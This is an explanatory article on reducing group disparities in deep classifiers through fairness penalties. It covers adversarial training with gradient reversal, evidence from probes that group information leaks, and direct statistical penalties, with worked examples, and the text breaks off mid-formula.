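# Using a sensitive-attribute classifier to reduce group disparities in deep classifiers

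## Group disparities and the penalty added to training

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as biographies into occupations or X-rays into healthy and diseased. A deep classifier does this with a many-layered neural network. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its answers fit a large set of labelled examples. The trained network can be accurate on average but work noticeably worse for some groups of people than for others, even if it never receives data on group membership. The sensitive attribute is the characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex, ethnicity or age. One widely studied remedy adds a penalty to the usual measure of error during training. The penalty rises as the predictions become more dependent on group, and it often comes from a second network, called the group classifier, which predicts the sensitive attribute. The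 network that does the original task is called the task classifier.

Occupation prediction is a standard example. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) gathered 397,340 online biographies, removed the opening sentence of each (which names the occupation), and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. A simple classifier based on word counts recognised 71% of the male surgeons in the test data but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up only 14.6% of surgeons, so out of 1,000 surgeons, the classifier would find about 80 of the 146 women and about 606 of the 854 men. A recruiter working from the surgeons it correctly identified would have a list that is 11.6% women.

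A deep network trained on the same biographies showed the same pattern. The smaller the share of women in an occupation, the worse the network recognised them relative to men. Newer models still have this problem. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, a 2026 paper on language models, reports that Llama-3.1 had an accuracy of 72.4% on a smaller version of the dataset, with a typical gap between men and women within an occupation (a root-mean-square average) of 28.5 points. In medicine, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested a network that matches board-certified radiologists at spotting several conditions on chest X-rays. It wrongly labelled patients as healthy more often if they were female, young or Black, and its gaps between groups were larger than the radiologists'.

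### Why training picks up the group

The deep network of De-Arteaga and colleagues turns each word of a biography into a vector, runs a recurrent layer over the sequence in both directions, and combines the outputs into one vector with a weighted sum. The last layer uses this vector, called the representation, to compute a score for each of the 28 occupations. The softmax function then converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

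Training then measures the network's error with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true occupation. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The procedure averages this loss over a small batch of biographies, computes the gradient (how the loss would change with a tiny change in each weight), and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Plain training, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), repeats this step thousands of times.

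This procedure can produce group disparities even though it never uses group membership. If few surgeons are women, any wording that is more common in women's biographies is evidence against "surgeon", and a weight that lowers the surgeon score on such wording lowers the average loss. Women who are surgeons then get lower scores for their correct occupation. Group size also matters. *Fairness in Deep Learning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2019) points out that a network that cannot fit every group equally well will fit the majority, because doing so minimises overall error. Cross-entropy has no specific penalty for a bad result on the worst-served group, so large disparities can persist alongside strong average performance, as *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) notes.

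Withholding the sensitive attribute fails to remove group disparities whenever other inputs reveal it, as a postcode or surname can indicate race. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call this situation "redundant encodings" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies in their dataset, which narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy but did not close them. A classifier trained to predict gender from the scrubbed text was right 68.2% of the time on a balanced sample, where chance was 50%. The text still contained words like "husband" and "mother", and deleting every word correlated with gender would leave little text.

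Withholding the sensitive attribute can prevent a model from correcting for group differences. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, built a toy problem in which the inputs are a person's group r (0 or 1) and a measurement u that is one unit higher on average in group 1. Plain training gave both inputs a positive weight of 0.7. Deleting r would leave a model that relies on u, which still carries information about the group. When they penalised dependence on group instead, the model learned a weight of 0.6 for u and −0.6 for r, so the r term subtracted the group's effect on u.

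A deep network may also encode the group when the task does not require it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to tell positive from negative tweets, on data in which the two racial groups were equally common under both labels. They then trained a new classifier, called a probe, on the finished network's representations. The probe's accuracy, called the leakage, was 64.5% in identifying the author's group, compared with 50% for guessing. Yang and colleagues applied a probe to the X-ray network, which was trained without demographic labels, and it separated female from male patients with an AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

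Leakage alone does not prove harm, because the last layer may not use the information a probe can find. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that their network put weight on the word "women" even for occupations with little or no gap.

### Measuring the gap

Whether a classifier has a disparity, and how large it is, depends on what is measured. In a hypothetical example, a lender uses a classifier to predict who will repay a loan. "Positive" means that the person repays. The base rate, the share of a group whose true label is positive, is 60% in group A and 30% in group B.

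| | People | Truly positive | Of these, predicted positive | Truly negative | Of these, predicted positive | All predicted positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 60 | 48 | 40 | 8 | 56 |
| Group B | 100 | 30 | 18 | 70 | 7 | 25 |

Accuracy gives no hint of trouble: the classifier is right about 80 people in group A and 81 in group B.

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups A and B in the share of positive predictions, |P(Ŷ = 1 | A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | B)|, where Ŷ is the prediction. Here it is 56% − 25% = 31 percentage points.

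The true positive rate is the share of truly positive people whom the classifier marks positive. It is 48/60 = 80% in group A and 18/30 = 60% in group B, so the true positive rate gap is 20 percentage points. Creditworthy people in group B are twice as likely to be refused. Hardt and colleagues call the absence of this gap equal opportunity. With many categories, as in occupation prediction, researchers compute the gap for each category and average the results.

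The equalized odds gap also includes the difference in false positive rate, the share of truly negative people whom the classifier marks positive. Here the rates are 8/40 = 20% and 7/70 = 10%. Papers combine the differences in true and false positive rates differently. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) adds them, which here gives 20 + 10 = 30 points, while taking the larger would give 20. Published figures are comparable only if they use the same convention.

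A perfect classifier would approve exactly the 60 people in group A and the 30 in group B who will repay. Both groups would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero, so the equalized odds gap would be zero. The demographic parity gap would still be 30 points, barely less than before. Demographic parity rules out the perfect classifier whenever base rates differ, which was a main reason Hardt and colleagues rejected demographic parity.

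They had another, which the same table illustrates. Suppose the lender approves 40 creditworthy people in group A and 40 people chosen at random in group B, of whom 12 will repay on average. The demographic parity gap is zero, but the true positive rate is 67% in group A and 40% in group B, and 28 people in group B get loans they will not repay.

Demographic parity can still be useful when the labels are unreliable. Equalized odds assumes the recorded labels are correct, so if past discrimination shaped them, a classifier can satisfy it while reproducing the discrimination. Demographic parity does not use the labels, which Du and colleagues count as an advantage in areas like employment and criminal justice, where reliable ground truth is hard to obtain. The right measure depends on whether the labels can be trusted, which no training method can determine.

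### The penalised objective

Almost every method that intervenes during training fits one template, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, write as a utility term plus a weighted fairness term:

total loss = task loss + λ × D(prediction, group)

The task loss is the cross-entropy from before. D is a measure of dependence that is zero when the prediction carries no information about the group. Measuring the dependence separately among people with the same true label targets equalized odds instead of demographic parity. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) handles both criteria with mutual information, which is zero exactly when two variables are independent. Other methods compare average predictions or representations between groups, or use the error of a group classifier.

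The penalty weight λ sets how much the fairness term counts. At λ = 0 the template reduces to plain training, while a very large λ pushes towards a classifier that gives everyone the same answer, which treats people equally but has no predictive value. λ has no natural scale, so its values are hard to compare across papers. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of such methods, searched values from 0.2 to 4 for one kind of penalty and from 50 to 1,000 for another.

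Gradient steps require D to change smoothly with the weights, but a yes-or-no decision jumps when a score crosses the threshold. Penalties therefore use the predicted probabilities in each batch. Two groups can have equal average probabilities and still differ in how often they cross the threshold, so a penalty near zero in training does not guarantee a gap near zero in the decisions. The estimate is also noisy when a batch contains only a few people from a small group.

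Monnier and colleagues expect the extra term to reduce accuracy on the training data, since it pulls the network away from the best fit to those data. They argue that this is acceptable, even desirable, when the data are biased. Experiments are needed to determine how much accuracy the network loses on new data, and for whom.

### Where the group classifier stands

The template requires each person's group label during training, but these labels are often missing. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey by Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), lists the usual causes as privacy law, rules that bar lenders from collecting such data, and people declining to answer. A group classifier that takes the raw input can supply predicted labels, called proxy group labels, instead. *FairLLaVA* (2026) tests this for chest X-rays, using ready-made predictors of sex, age and race trained on images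 from other hospitals. Used this way, the group classifier only supplies the group labels in D, so its mistakes become errors in the penalty, and it sends no gradient to the task classifier.

A group classifier placed on the representation does shape the task classifier. Elazar and Goldberg split their network into an encoder, which produces the representation, and a last layer, which makes the prediction. The group classifier branches off between them, and its gradient changes the encoder's weights so that group becomes harder to predict. If the representation holds no information about group, no prediction computed from it can hold any either, including predictions for a later task. However, the encoder may have to discard features that help with the task because they also correlate with group.

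Zhang and colleagues attach their group classifier to the task classifier's output. It receives only the predicted probabilities, so the representation can retain information about group as long as the final prediction does not reveal it. For equalized odds, they also give the group classifier the true label, because even a perfect task classifier's predictions can reveal information about group. In the lending table, guessing "A" for the 90 people who repay and "B" for the 110 who do not is correct for 60 + 70 = 130 of the 200 people, or 65%. Reducing the group classifier's accuracy to 50% would therefore force the task classifier to make errors. With the true label, the group classifier can gain only from what the prediction adds to that label.

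Real data show the same pattern. *TaCo* (2023) finds that occupation alone predicts gender in the biographies with 62% accuracy. By comparison, always guessing "man" would be right only about 54% of the time in the sample of biographies used in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026).

In either of the last two positions, the group classifier can be trained beforehand and frozen, or it can be an adversary that keeps training while the task classifier learns to make it fail.

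### The recurring datasets

Most of the evidence comes from six datasets. Adult holds 45,222 records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with sex or race as the sensitive attribute. CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling" or "attractive", and the groups are usually men and women. UTKFace has 23,705 face images labelled with age, gender and ethnicity, and the task is generally to predict age group.

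Bias in Bios is the collection of biographies described above. Moji derives from Elazar and Goldberg's tweet dataset. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021), the task is to classify the tweets as happy or sad after the emoji are removed, and the groups are writers of African American English and writers of Standard American English. These group labels were predicted by a model from each writer's words and location. CheXpert contains 223,458 chest X-rays from 64,925 patients at Stanford, with labels for 14 findings and records of sex, age and race.

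Without an added penalty, the gap between groups varies widely with the dataset and the task. Han and colleagues measured a demographic parity gap between the sexes of 16.7 points on Adult and 25.7 on UTKFace. On the same CelebA photographs, the gap was 14.1 points for detecting a smile and 52.4 for predicting the label "attractive".

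## The case for an adversary trained alongside the classifier

If even the best possible group classifier, tested on equal numbers of people from each group, can predict group from a network's representation no better than chance, then the representation has the same distribution in every group. Researchers call this marginal invariance. The same holds for anything a later layer computes from the representation. This is the core argument for training against an adversary.

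With an adversary, nobody has to choose which statistic to compare between groups, because a neural network can in principle detect any difference. The protection also covers predictions not yet planned. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes an organisation that sells representations of its data to outside firms. Some of these firms care only about accuracy, while others want to discriminate. If even a firm that tries to recover group membership from the representations fails, a firm that cares only about accuracy cannot treat the groups differently by accident.

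### Origins

The technique was first developed for classifiers that train on one dataset and then have to work on another. Ganin and Lempitsky, in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), attached a second classifier that predicts which dataset an input comes from, and trained the encoder to make that prediction fail. A longer treatment, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), describes the aim as learning features from which the second classifier cannot tell the datasets apart. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015), Edwards and Storkey had the second classifier predict demographic group instead, with demographic parity as the goal.

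In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (2017), Beutel and colleagues then studied which people the adversary should train on. Equal numbers from each group worked much better than a random sample. One likely reason is that if 90% of the sample are men, the adversary can be right 90% of the time by always predicting "man", so it learns little from the representation. The adversary also needed remarkably few people with known group labels, which helps where such labels are scarce.

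### The objective and one training step

The task classifier and the adversary train on the same expression in opposite directions:

min over task classifier, max over adversary: task loss − λ × adversary loss

The adversary's loss is the cross-entropy of its group prediction, so D in the previous section's template is the negative of this loss. Training updates the adversary's weights to lower the loss and the encoder's weights to raise it, while the last layer is updated using only the task loss. With two groups of equal size, an adversary that always predicts a 50% probability for each group has a loss of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), so the loss should settle at this value once the representation holds no information about group.

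One training step on a batch of biographies runs as follows.

1. The encoder turns the biographies into representations. The last layer computes occupation probabilities from these vectors, and the adversary computes group probabilities from the same vectors.
2. The procedure computes the gradient of the adversary's loss and moves the adversary's weights in the direction that lowers it, as in any other training.
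3. The gradient continues backwards towards the encoder through a gradient reversal layer. This layer has no weights. It leaves the representation unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The encoder's weights then move according to the sum of this reversed gradient and the gradient of the task loss.

Suppose that, with respect to one encoder weight, the task loss has a gradient of 0.2 and the adversary's loss has a gradient of 0.5. Plain training would lower this weight. With λ = 1, the combined gradient is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the step raises the weight, which makes the group harder to predict but slightly worsens the fit. With λ = 0.2, the combined gradient is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the weight falls as in plain training.

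Gradient reversal lets all the parts train in a single backward pass. Madras and colleagues instead alternate between updating the encoder and last layer, with the adversary held fixed, and updating the adversary. Gradient reversal is still used, for example in the chest X-ray classifier that Rashid, Imam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Stride-Net*.

### An adversary that reads only the output

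Zhang and colleagues, whose adversary reads only the predicted probabilities, also changed the update. Let g be the gradient of the task loss and h the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the task classifier's weights. The weights then move against

g − proj(g onto h) − λh

The last term is the usual reversed gradient. The middle term removes the part of g that lies along h. Without it, a step that lowers the task loss can also lower the adversary's loss, which makes the group easier to predict.

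If a task classifier has two weights, with task gradient g = (2, 2), adversary gradient h = (1, 0) and λ = 0.5, then the expression without the projection is g − λh = (1.5, 2). Training moves against it, so the first weight falls, and the adversary's loss falls too. Subtracting the projection of g onto h, which is (2, 0), gives (−0.5, 2). The first weight now rises, which raises the adversary's loss, while the second weight continues to fall. The task loss still falls, but less than half as fast. Ordinary gradient reversal doesn't include the projection, so with a small λ the task gradient can outweigh the reversed one.

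For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so the predictions help it only if they carry further information about the group. Zhang and colleagues tested this version on the Adult dataset, predicting high income with sex as the sensitive attribute. The equalized odds gap, the sum of the differences between men and women in true and false positive rates, fell from 14.9 points to 1.6, while accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The true positive rate for women barely changed, from 55.1% to 55.4%, while the rate for men fell from 63.3% to 56.5%. The classifier reached near-equality mainly by missing more high-earning men and by wrongly marking more women as high earners (6.5% of those with lower incomes, up from 2.5%). The classifier was a logistic regression, which has a single layer of weights, so the result is limited evidence about how training behaves in a deep network.

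### What a perfect adversary would guarantee

Madras and colleagues score the adversary by adding the shares of group A and group B that it identifies correctly, then subtracting 1. Guessing scores 0 and perfect identification scores 1. They prove that the best adversary's score is at least as large as the demographic parity gap of any classifier that uses the representation.

The proof uses the task classifier as an adversary. In the lending example of the previous section, the classifier approved 56% of group A and 25% of group B, a gap of 31 points. An adversary could answer "A" for everyone the classifier approves and "B" for everyone it refuses. It would be right about 56% of group A and 75% of group B, for a score of 0.56 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.31, so the best adversary must score at least 0.31.

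The theorem also limits the demographic parity gap of any classifier that uses the representation. If the best adversary has an average accuracy of 55% over the two groups, it scores 0.10, and the gap can be at most 10 points. If its average accuracy is 50%, the gap must be zero.

For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, and its score is the sum of its scores on people who repay and on people who do not. In the same example, the rule "approved means A" scores (0.80 + 0.40 − 1) + (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30, which equals the equalized odds gap of 30 points. When the best adversary scores zero, the representation has the same distribution in every group among people with the same true label. A perfect task classifier is still possible under this class-conditional invariance, but not under marginal invariance when base rates differ.

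Zhang and colleagues prove a related result for their output-only version. If even an optimal adversary does no better with the prediction than without it, the prediction satisfies the chosen criterion. Their proof that training reaches such a point assumes that training converges and that the adversary's loss is convex in one set of weights and concave in the other. They acknowledge that neural networks seldom meet these conditions.

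Madras and colleagues tested whether an encoder trained against an adversary also reduces disparities in predictions it was not trained for. They used the health records of more than 60,000 patients, with age over or under 70 as the sensitive attribute. Alongside the adversary, they trained a network to reconstruct the original record from the representation, so that the encoder would retain useful information. They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on its output for ten new tasks, each predicting whether a patient would file an insurance claim for a particular condition. The equalized odds gap averaged 15.8 points, compared with 26.1 for networks trained directly on the records. With an encoder trained against an output-only adversary, the gap was 24.9 points, almost no improvement. The loss of accuracy was only slightly larger than with the other transferred encoders.

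The representation still contained some information about age group. A separate probe identified the group with 76.1% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a network trained without a fairness term and about 74% for always guessing the larger group. The adversary had removed roughly half of the age-group information that the probe could detect and two-fifths of the gap between the groups.

### Why an adversary at chance proves little

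The theorems concern the best possible adversary, but training uses only the current one. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) states the difference exactly. The mutual information between group and representation is at least the entropy of the group label minus the adversary's expected cross-entropy loss. With two equal groups the entropy is 0.69 nats, so an adversary with an expected loss of 0.60 shows that the representation holds at least 0.09 nats of information about the group. A loss of 0.69 doesn't show that the representation is free of group information, because a better adversary might have had a lower loss.

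An adversary that is too simple can give a misleading result. Öztürk and colleagues studied the vectors that a face recognition network produces, from which a small neural network could predict gender with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on women and men) of 95.8%. They then applied LEACE, a formula that removes everything a linear classifier could use. The accuracy of a linear classifier fell to 48.0%, but that of the neural network was 96.0%. Someone who checked only with a linear classifier would have wrongly concluded that the gender information was gone.

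An adversary can also lag behind the encoder. For example, one number in the representation might be positive for women and negative for men. The adversary learns this rule, and the reversed gradient pushes the encoder to swap the signs. The adversary now misclassifies everyone, even though the group is as easy to predict from the representation as before. The adversary then relearns the rule, the encoder swaps the signs back, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

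The shape of the loss makes such oscillation more likely. An adversary that gives the true group a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, while one that gives it 1% has a loss of 4.6. The encoder's objective therefore rewards making the adversary confidently wrong more than leaving it unsure. Zhang and colleagues call the method "hard to get right and often touchy" and say that poorly chosen settings make it diverge quickly.

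Removing a sensitive attribute completely can also conflict with the task. If a vector identifies a person, it also identifies that person's gender, so a face recognition system cannot remove gender entirely and still recognise everyone. Occupation prediction has a milder version of this conflict, because occupation is itself a clue to gender.

### What fresh probes find after training

Elazar and Goldberg documented the problem in 2018. Besides the sentiment task described earlier, they trained networks to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user. The groups were again equally common under each label, so hiding the group did not require hiding the label. The adversary had one hidden layer, and its accuracy ended up around chance (50%) in every setting. They then froze each encoder and trained a new probe on its representations.

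| Task | Group | Task accuracy, plain training | Task accuracy, with adversary | Probe accuracy, plain training | Probe accuracy, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training lowered the leakage every time, but by very different amounts. It removed 59% of the above-chance accuracy for race in the sentiment task and only 16% for gender.

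In the sentiment task, the adversary was 49.0% accurate and the probe was 56.0% accurate, although both had the same architecture and used the same tweets. On 166,000 new tweets, the probe reached 59.7%. By the scoring rule of Madras and colleagues, the probe therefore has a demographic parity gap of about 19 points, so a classifier built on the representation can have a gap that large. The sentiment classifier may have a much smaller gap.

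The two networks had the same architecture, so the adversary's size cannot explain the difference. Memorisation of the training tweets does not explain it either, because when Elazar and Goldberg trained probes on most of those tweets, the probes were still 58.1% to 64.3% accurate on the rest.

They repeated the sentiment experiment ten times and found that tweets whose group was identified by at least nine of the ten probes contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes split evenly. A rare word gets few updates during training, so its vector may keep an association with one group that the adversary rarely penalises. This can explain only part of the leakage, because further tests traced most of it to the recurrent layer that combines the word vectors.

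The same pattern appears in recent work on face recognition. Öztürk and colleagues trained a version of their method at four penalty weights. The adversary's balanced accuracy on gender never exceeded 51.8%, but a neural network trained afterwards on the same models' output always scored at least 62.2%. In this version, the adversary received the output vector with random noise added, while the later network received it without noise. The comparison therefore overstates the effect of lag alone, but it shows that the adversary's accuracy was a poor guide to how much gender information remained in the vectors the system would store.

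Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, met this problem when predicting the age of mice from gene activity. They used five public datasets and held out three of them in turn for testing. The adversary predicted the animal's sex, the tissue, the sequencing equipment and the dataset of origin from a 60-number representation. Each training step updated the adversary five times and then updated the encoder twice against it. They tried penalty weights from 0.5 to 50 and also ran the model without an adversary.

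During training, the adversary's loss rose and levelled off, and its predictions became less correlated with the true attributes, as expected in theory. However, a logistic regression trained afterwards on the final representation still recovered a considerable part of the attribute information. The regression's accuracy mostly fell as the penalty weight rose, but not steadily.

Paul and colleagues suggest two causes: an adversary with too little capacity, and attributes that correlate with age itself. The second looks more plausible, since the probe was a far simpler model than the adversary. Two of the four attributes were technical and the subjects were mice, so the study is better evidence about how reliable adversarial training is than about how it affects people.

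An adversary also protects only the vector it takes as input. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, used gradient reversal while fine-tuning a language model to summarise hospital records. Probes then predicted patients' race only slightly better than chance from the vector the adversary had targeted, but much better from an average of the model's other internal vectors.

All of these studies measure success with a classifier trained after the encoder is fixed. *PASS* (2025), which is about protecting private attributes, treats this as a realistic attack, since anyone who can collect a system's outputs and some group labels can train such a classifier. The classifier also needs to be trained carefully. Öztürk and colleagues found that one network, trained without rescaling its inputs or balancing the groups, assigned every face to the majority group, which could be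 mistaken for successful removal of group information.

### Strengthening the adversary

Supporters reply that these failures call for better adversaries. Elazar and Goldberg trained against several at once, each starting from different random weights, hoping each would find a different trace of the group. In the sentiment task, using five adversaries lowered the probe's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but using two raised it to 57.4%. The task classifier learned nothing for the first five passes through the data with five adversaries, and never learned the task with ten.

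No adversary size or penalty weight removed the leakage on every task, and the best setting differed from task to task. Expanding the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to 8,000 cut the leakage of gender from 58.5% to 55.4% but did not help with race. Setting the penalty weight λ to 5 cut the leakage of age to 53.2%, but it lowered task accuracy by 3.5 points and left the sentiment classifier doing no better than chance. On a version of the sentiment data in which race and sentiment were correlated, leakage was 60.6% with the standard adversary and higher with every larger one.

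Changing the strength of the penalty over time has also had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues found that their method often drifted towards demographic parity when they wanted equalized odds. The method improved when they increased λ with the square root of the number of steps while shrinking the step size. Elazar and Goldberg saw no benefit from training the adversary alone before turning on the reversed gradient. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) proposes dampening the interaction between encoder and adversary to remedy instability. Its conclusion still warns that a strong classifier may detect what a weak adversary missed, and proposes using a series of increasingly strong adversaries.

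More adversary updates per step should reduce the lag but slow training. The five updates that Paul and colleagues used did not prevent leakage. Öztürk and colleagues use three in their main method and make two other changes. The adversary also trains on stored vectors from the last 256 batches, so that it keeps track of directions the encoder used earlier. The encoder trains to bring the adversary's answers close to 50% instead of making them wrong, so training no longer rewards it for swapping signs.

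This method gives the best evidence that an adversary can work. Öztürk and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on the finished vectors, and the strongest predicted gender with a balanced accuracy of at most 52.5%. The system still recognised 82.4% of true matches, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method at the same level of leakage. But when they removed the components one by one, they found that the advantage came from a good starting point for the encoder and a term that preserves similarities between pictures of the same person. Stronger adversaries alone have yet to produce a result like this. Over most of the range of leakage, an earlier face recognition method that used an ensemble of adversaries did worse than compressing the vectors without using gender labels.

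A less ambitious option is to let the adversary read only the classifier's output. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a very simple adversary is then enough, even for a complex task classifier, provided that label and group are both categorical. This option gives up the protection for later predictions, as the ten health tasks showed. Madras and colleagues point out that the best adversary of this kind has a score exactly equal to the gap between the groups. Training against it is therefore equivalent to adding the demographic parity gap or the equalized odds gap to the task loss, with no second network.

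## The case for penalising differences in predictions directly

A developer can calculate the gap between the groups' predictions in each batch and add it to the task loss, instead of training an adversary to find the gap. Gradient descent then reduces the gap and the task loss together.

Unlike an adversary, a statistic computed from the current batch cannot lag behind the encoder. Monnier and colleagues say that calculating their penalty from simple averages also reduces computation and avoids the underestimation and instability that lower bounds on mutual information can cause. The calculation is manageable because a yes-or-no task has one score per person, and comparing two sets of single numbers takes far less data than comparing two sets of long vectors.

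Penalising differences in predictions directly requires a recorded or predicted group label for each person, and it does not guard against group disparities in later predictions made from the model's representation. An adversary that receives only the model's output has the same two limitations.

### One batch by hand

The simplest penalty is the mean gap, λ × |mean score of group A − mean score of group B|, where a score is the predicted probability of a positive label. Suppose a batch contains four people from each group. Group A scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and group B scores 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The means are 0.70 and 0.40, so the penalty is 0.30λ.

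A small increase in any group A score raises the penalty by λ/4 times that increase, and the same increase in any group B score lowers the penalty by just as much. Gradient descent therefore pushes all four group A scores down and all four group B scores up.

The network computes each score p by applying the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, to a raw output. The score changes by p(1 − p) per unit of raw output, so the penalty's gradient with respect to the raw output is λp(1 − p)/4 in group A and the negative of this in group B. Its magnitude is largest for scores near 0.5. The table compares it with the gradient of the batch-averaged cross-entropy loss. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive total lowers the score.

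| Group and score | True label | Gradient of task loss | Gradient of penalty, λ = 1 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.9 | positive | −0.013 | +0.023 | +0.010 | falls |
| A, 0.8 | positive | −0.025 | +0.040 | +0.015 | falls |
| A, 0.6 | negative | +0.075 | +0.060 | +0.135 | falls |
| A, 0.5 | negative | +0.063 | +0.063 | +0.125 | falls |
| B, 0.6 | positive | −0.050 | −0.060 | −0.110 | rises |
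| B, 0.4 | positive | −0.075 | −0.060 | −0.135 | rises |
| B, 0.3 (two people) | negative | +0.038 | −0.053 | −0.015 | rises |

The penalty pushes the score towards the true label for four of these people and away from it for the other four. At λ = 1 it outweighs the task loss in all four conflicts, so the scores of two truly positive people in group A fall and those of two truly negative people in group B rise. At λ = 0.5 the task loss outweighs the penalty in all four, yet the gap still closes faster than under plain training. A moderate penalty can thus narrow the gap mostly by correcting mistakes that favour one group, while a large one starts to move scores away from correct labels. These figures assume that each raw output can move independently. In a real network all outputs depend on the same weights, so a push on one person's score also moves the scores of similar people in both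 groups.

Some methods square the gap instead of taking its absolute value. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) does this in its experiments with penalties. Squaring makes the penalty on this batch 0.09λ, and the penalty's gradient with respect to each score shrinks as the gap closes. With the absolute value, the gradient stays the same size until the means cross and then reverses, which can make the scores fluctuate around the point where the means are equal.

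### Equal averages can hide unequal decisions

Now suppose group A's scores are 0.5 and 0.5, while group B's are 0.1 and 0.9. Both means are 0.5, so the penalty is zero. With a decision threshold of 0.55, nobody in group A gets a positive decision but half of group B does, which is a demographic parity gap of 50 percentage points.

In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) define the "surrogate-fairness gap" as the difference between the gap in decisions and the gap in the smooth stand-in for those decisions. They find that it tends to be larger when the penalty uses raw outputs, which have no upper limit, because people far from the threshold can dominate the average. If the raw outputs in group A are −1, −1, −1 and 7, and all four in group B are 1, both means are 1, but at a threshold of zero, 25% of group A and 100% of group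 B get a positive decision. The covariance between raw output and group, a popular penalty, has this weakness because it is proportional to the gap in mean raw output.

Scores close to 0 or 1 limit the problem. If every score is within 0.05 of 0 or 1, rounding it to a decision moves each group's average by at most 0.05, so the gap in decisions exceeds the gap in scores by at most 0.10. (Khatti and colleagues state a tighter limit of 0.05, but it fails for one person scored 0.95 in one group and one scored 0.05 in the other: the gap is 0.90 in scores and 1 in decisions.)

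Khatti and colleagues bring the scores in the penalty closer to decisions by multiplying each score's distance from the threshold by a constant such as 50 and applying a sigmoid to the result. In the example above, this turns 0.5 into 0.08, 0.1 into almost 0, and 0.9 into almost 1. The means become 0.08 and 0.50, so the penalty now reflects most of the 50-point gap. In their experiments on Adult and on law school records, the results closely matched the chosen fairness limit with the steep sigmoid but missed it by a wide margin with an ordinary one. However, a steep sigmoid is almost flat away from the threshold, so the penalty has little effect during training on the people scored 0.1 and 0.9.

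The steep sigmoid also ties the penalty to one threshold, which an organisation may change after training. In the first batch, the demographic parity gap is 50 points at a threshold of 0.55 and 75 points at 0.45. The largest gap at any threshold is the Kolmogorov distance between the two groups' score distributions. *Metrizing Fairness* (Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn, 2022) uses this distance as the standard definition of a violation of demographic parity. It is zero only if the distributions are identical, which is the argument for comparing whole distributions during training, though with a distance better suited to gradient descent.

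### Ways to measure the difference

The oldest of the common penalties does not in fact solve the problem of equal averages. Kamishima and colleagues introduced it in 2012 as the "prejudice remover". It is the mutual information between the group g and the predicted label y:

I = Σ p(g, y) log [ p(g, y) / (p(g) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of group and label. In the first batch, half of the people are in group A and their mean score is 0.70, so p(A, positive) = 0.35. If group and prediction were independent, this probability would be 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275. Adding the terms for all four combinations gives 0.046 nats.

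Monnier and colleagues estimate these probabilities by averaging the scores in each batch. The penalty therefore depends only on the average scores, and is zero when one group's scores are 0.5 and 0.5 and another's are 0.1 and 0.9. Its advantage is that one formula covers any number of categories and groups. Monnier and colleagues used it in predicting hair colour (blond, brown or black) from CelebA photographs, with four groups defined by sex and by whether the person was labelled chubby. At the strongest setting, the mutual information fell by 96% and accuracy fell by 9.1%.

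Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does compare whole distributions. It starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two scores are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2σ²), which is 1 for equal scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines how quickly. If a and a′ stand for scores in group A, and b and b′ for scores in group B, then

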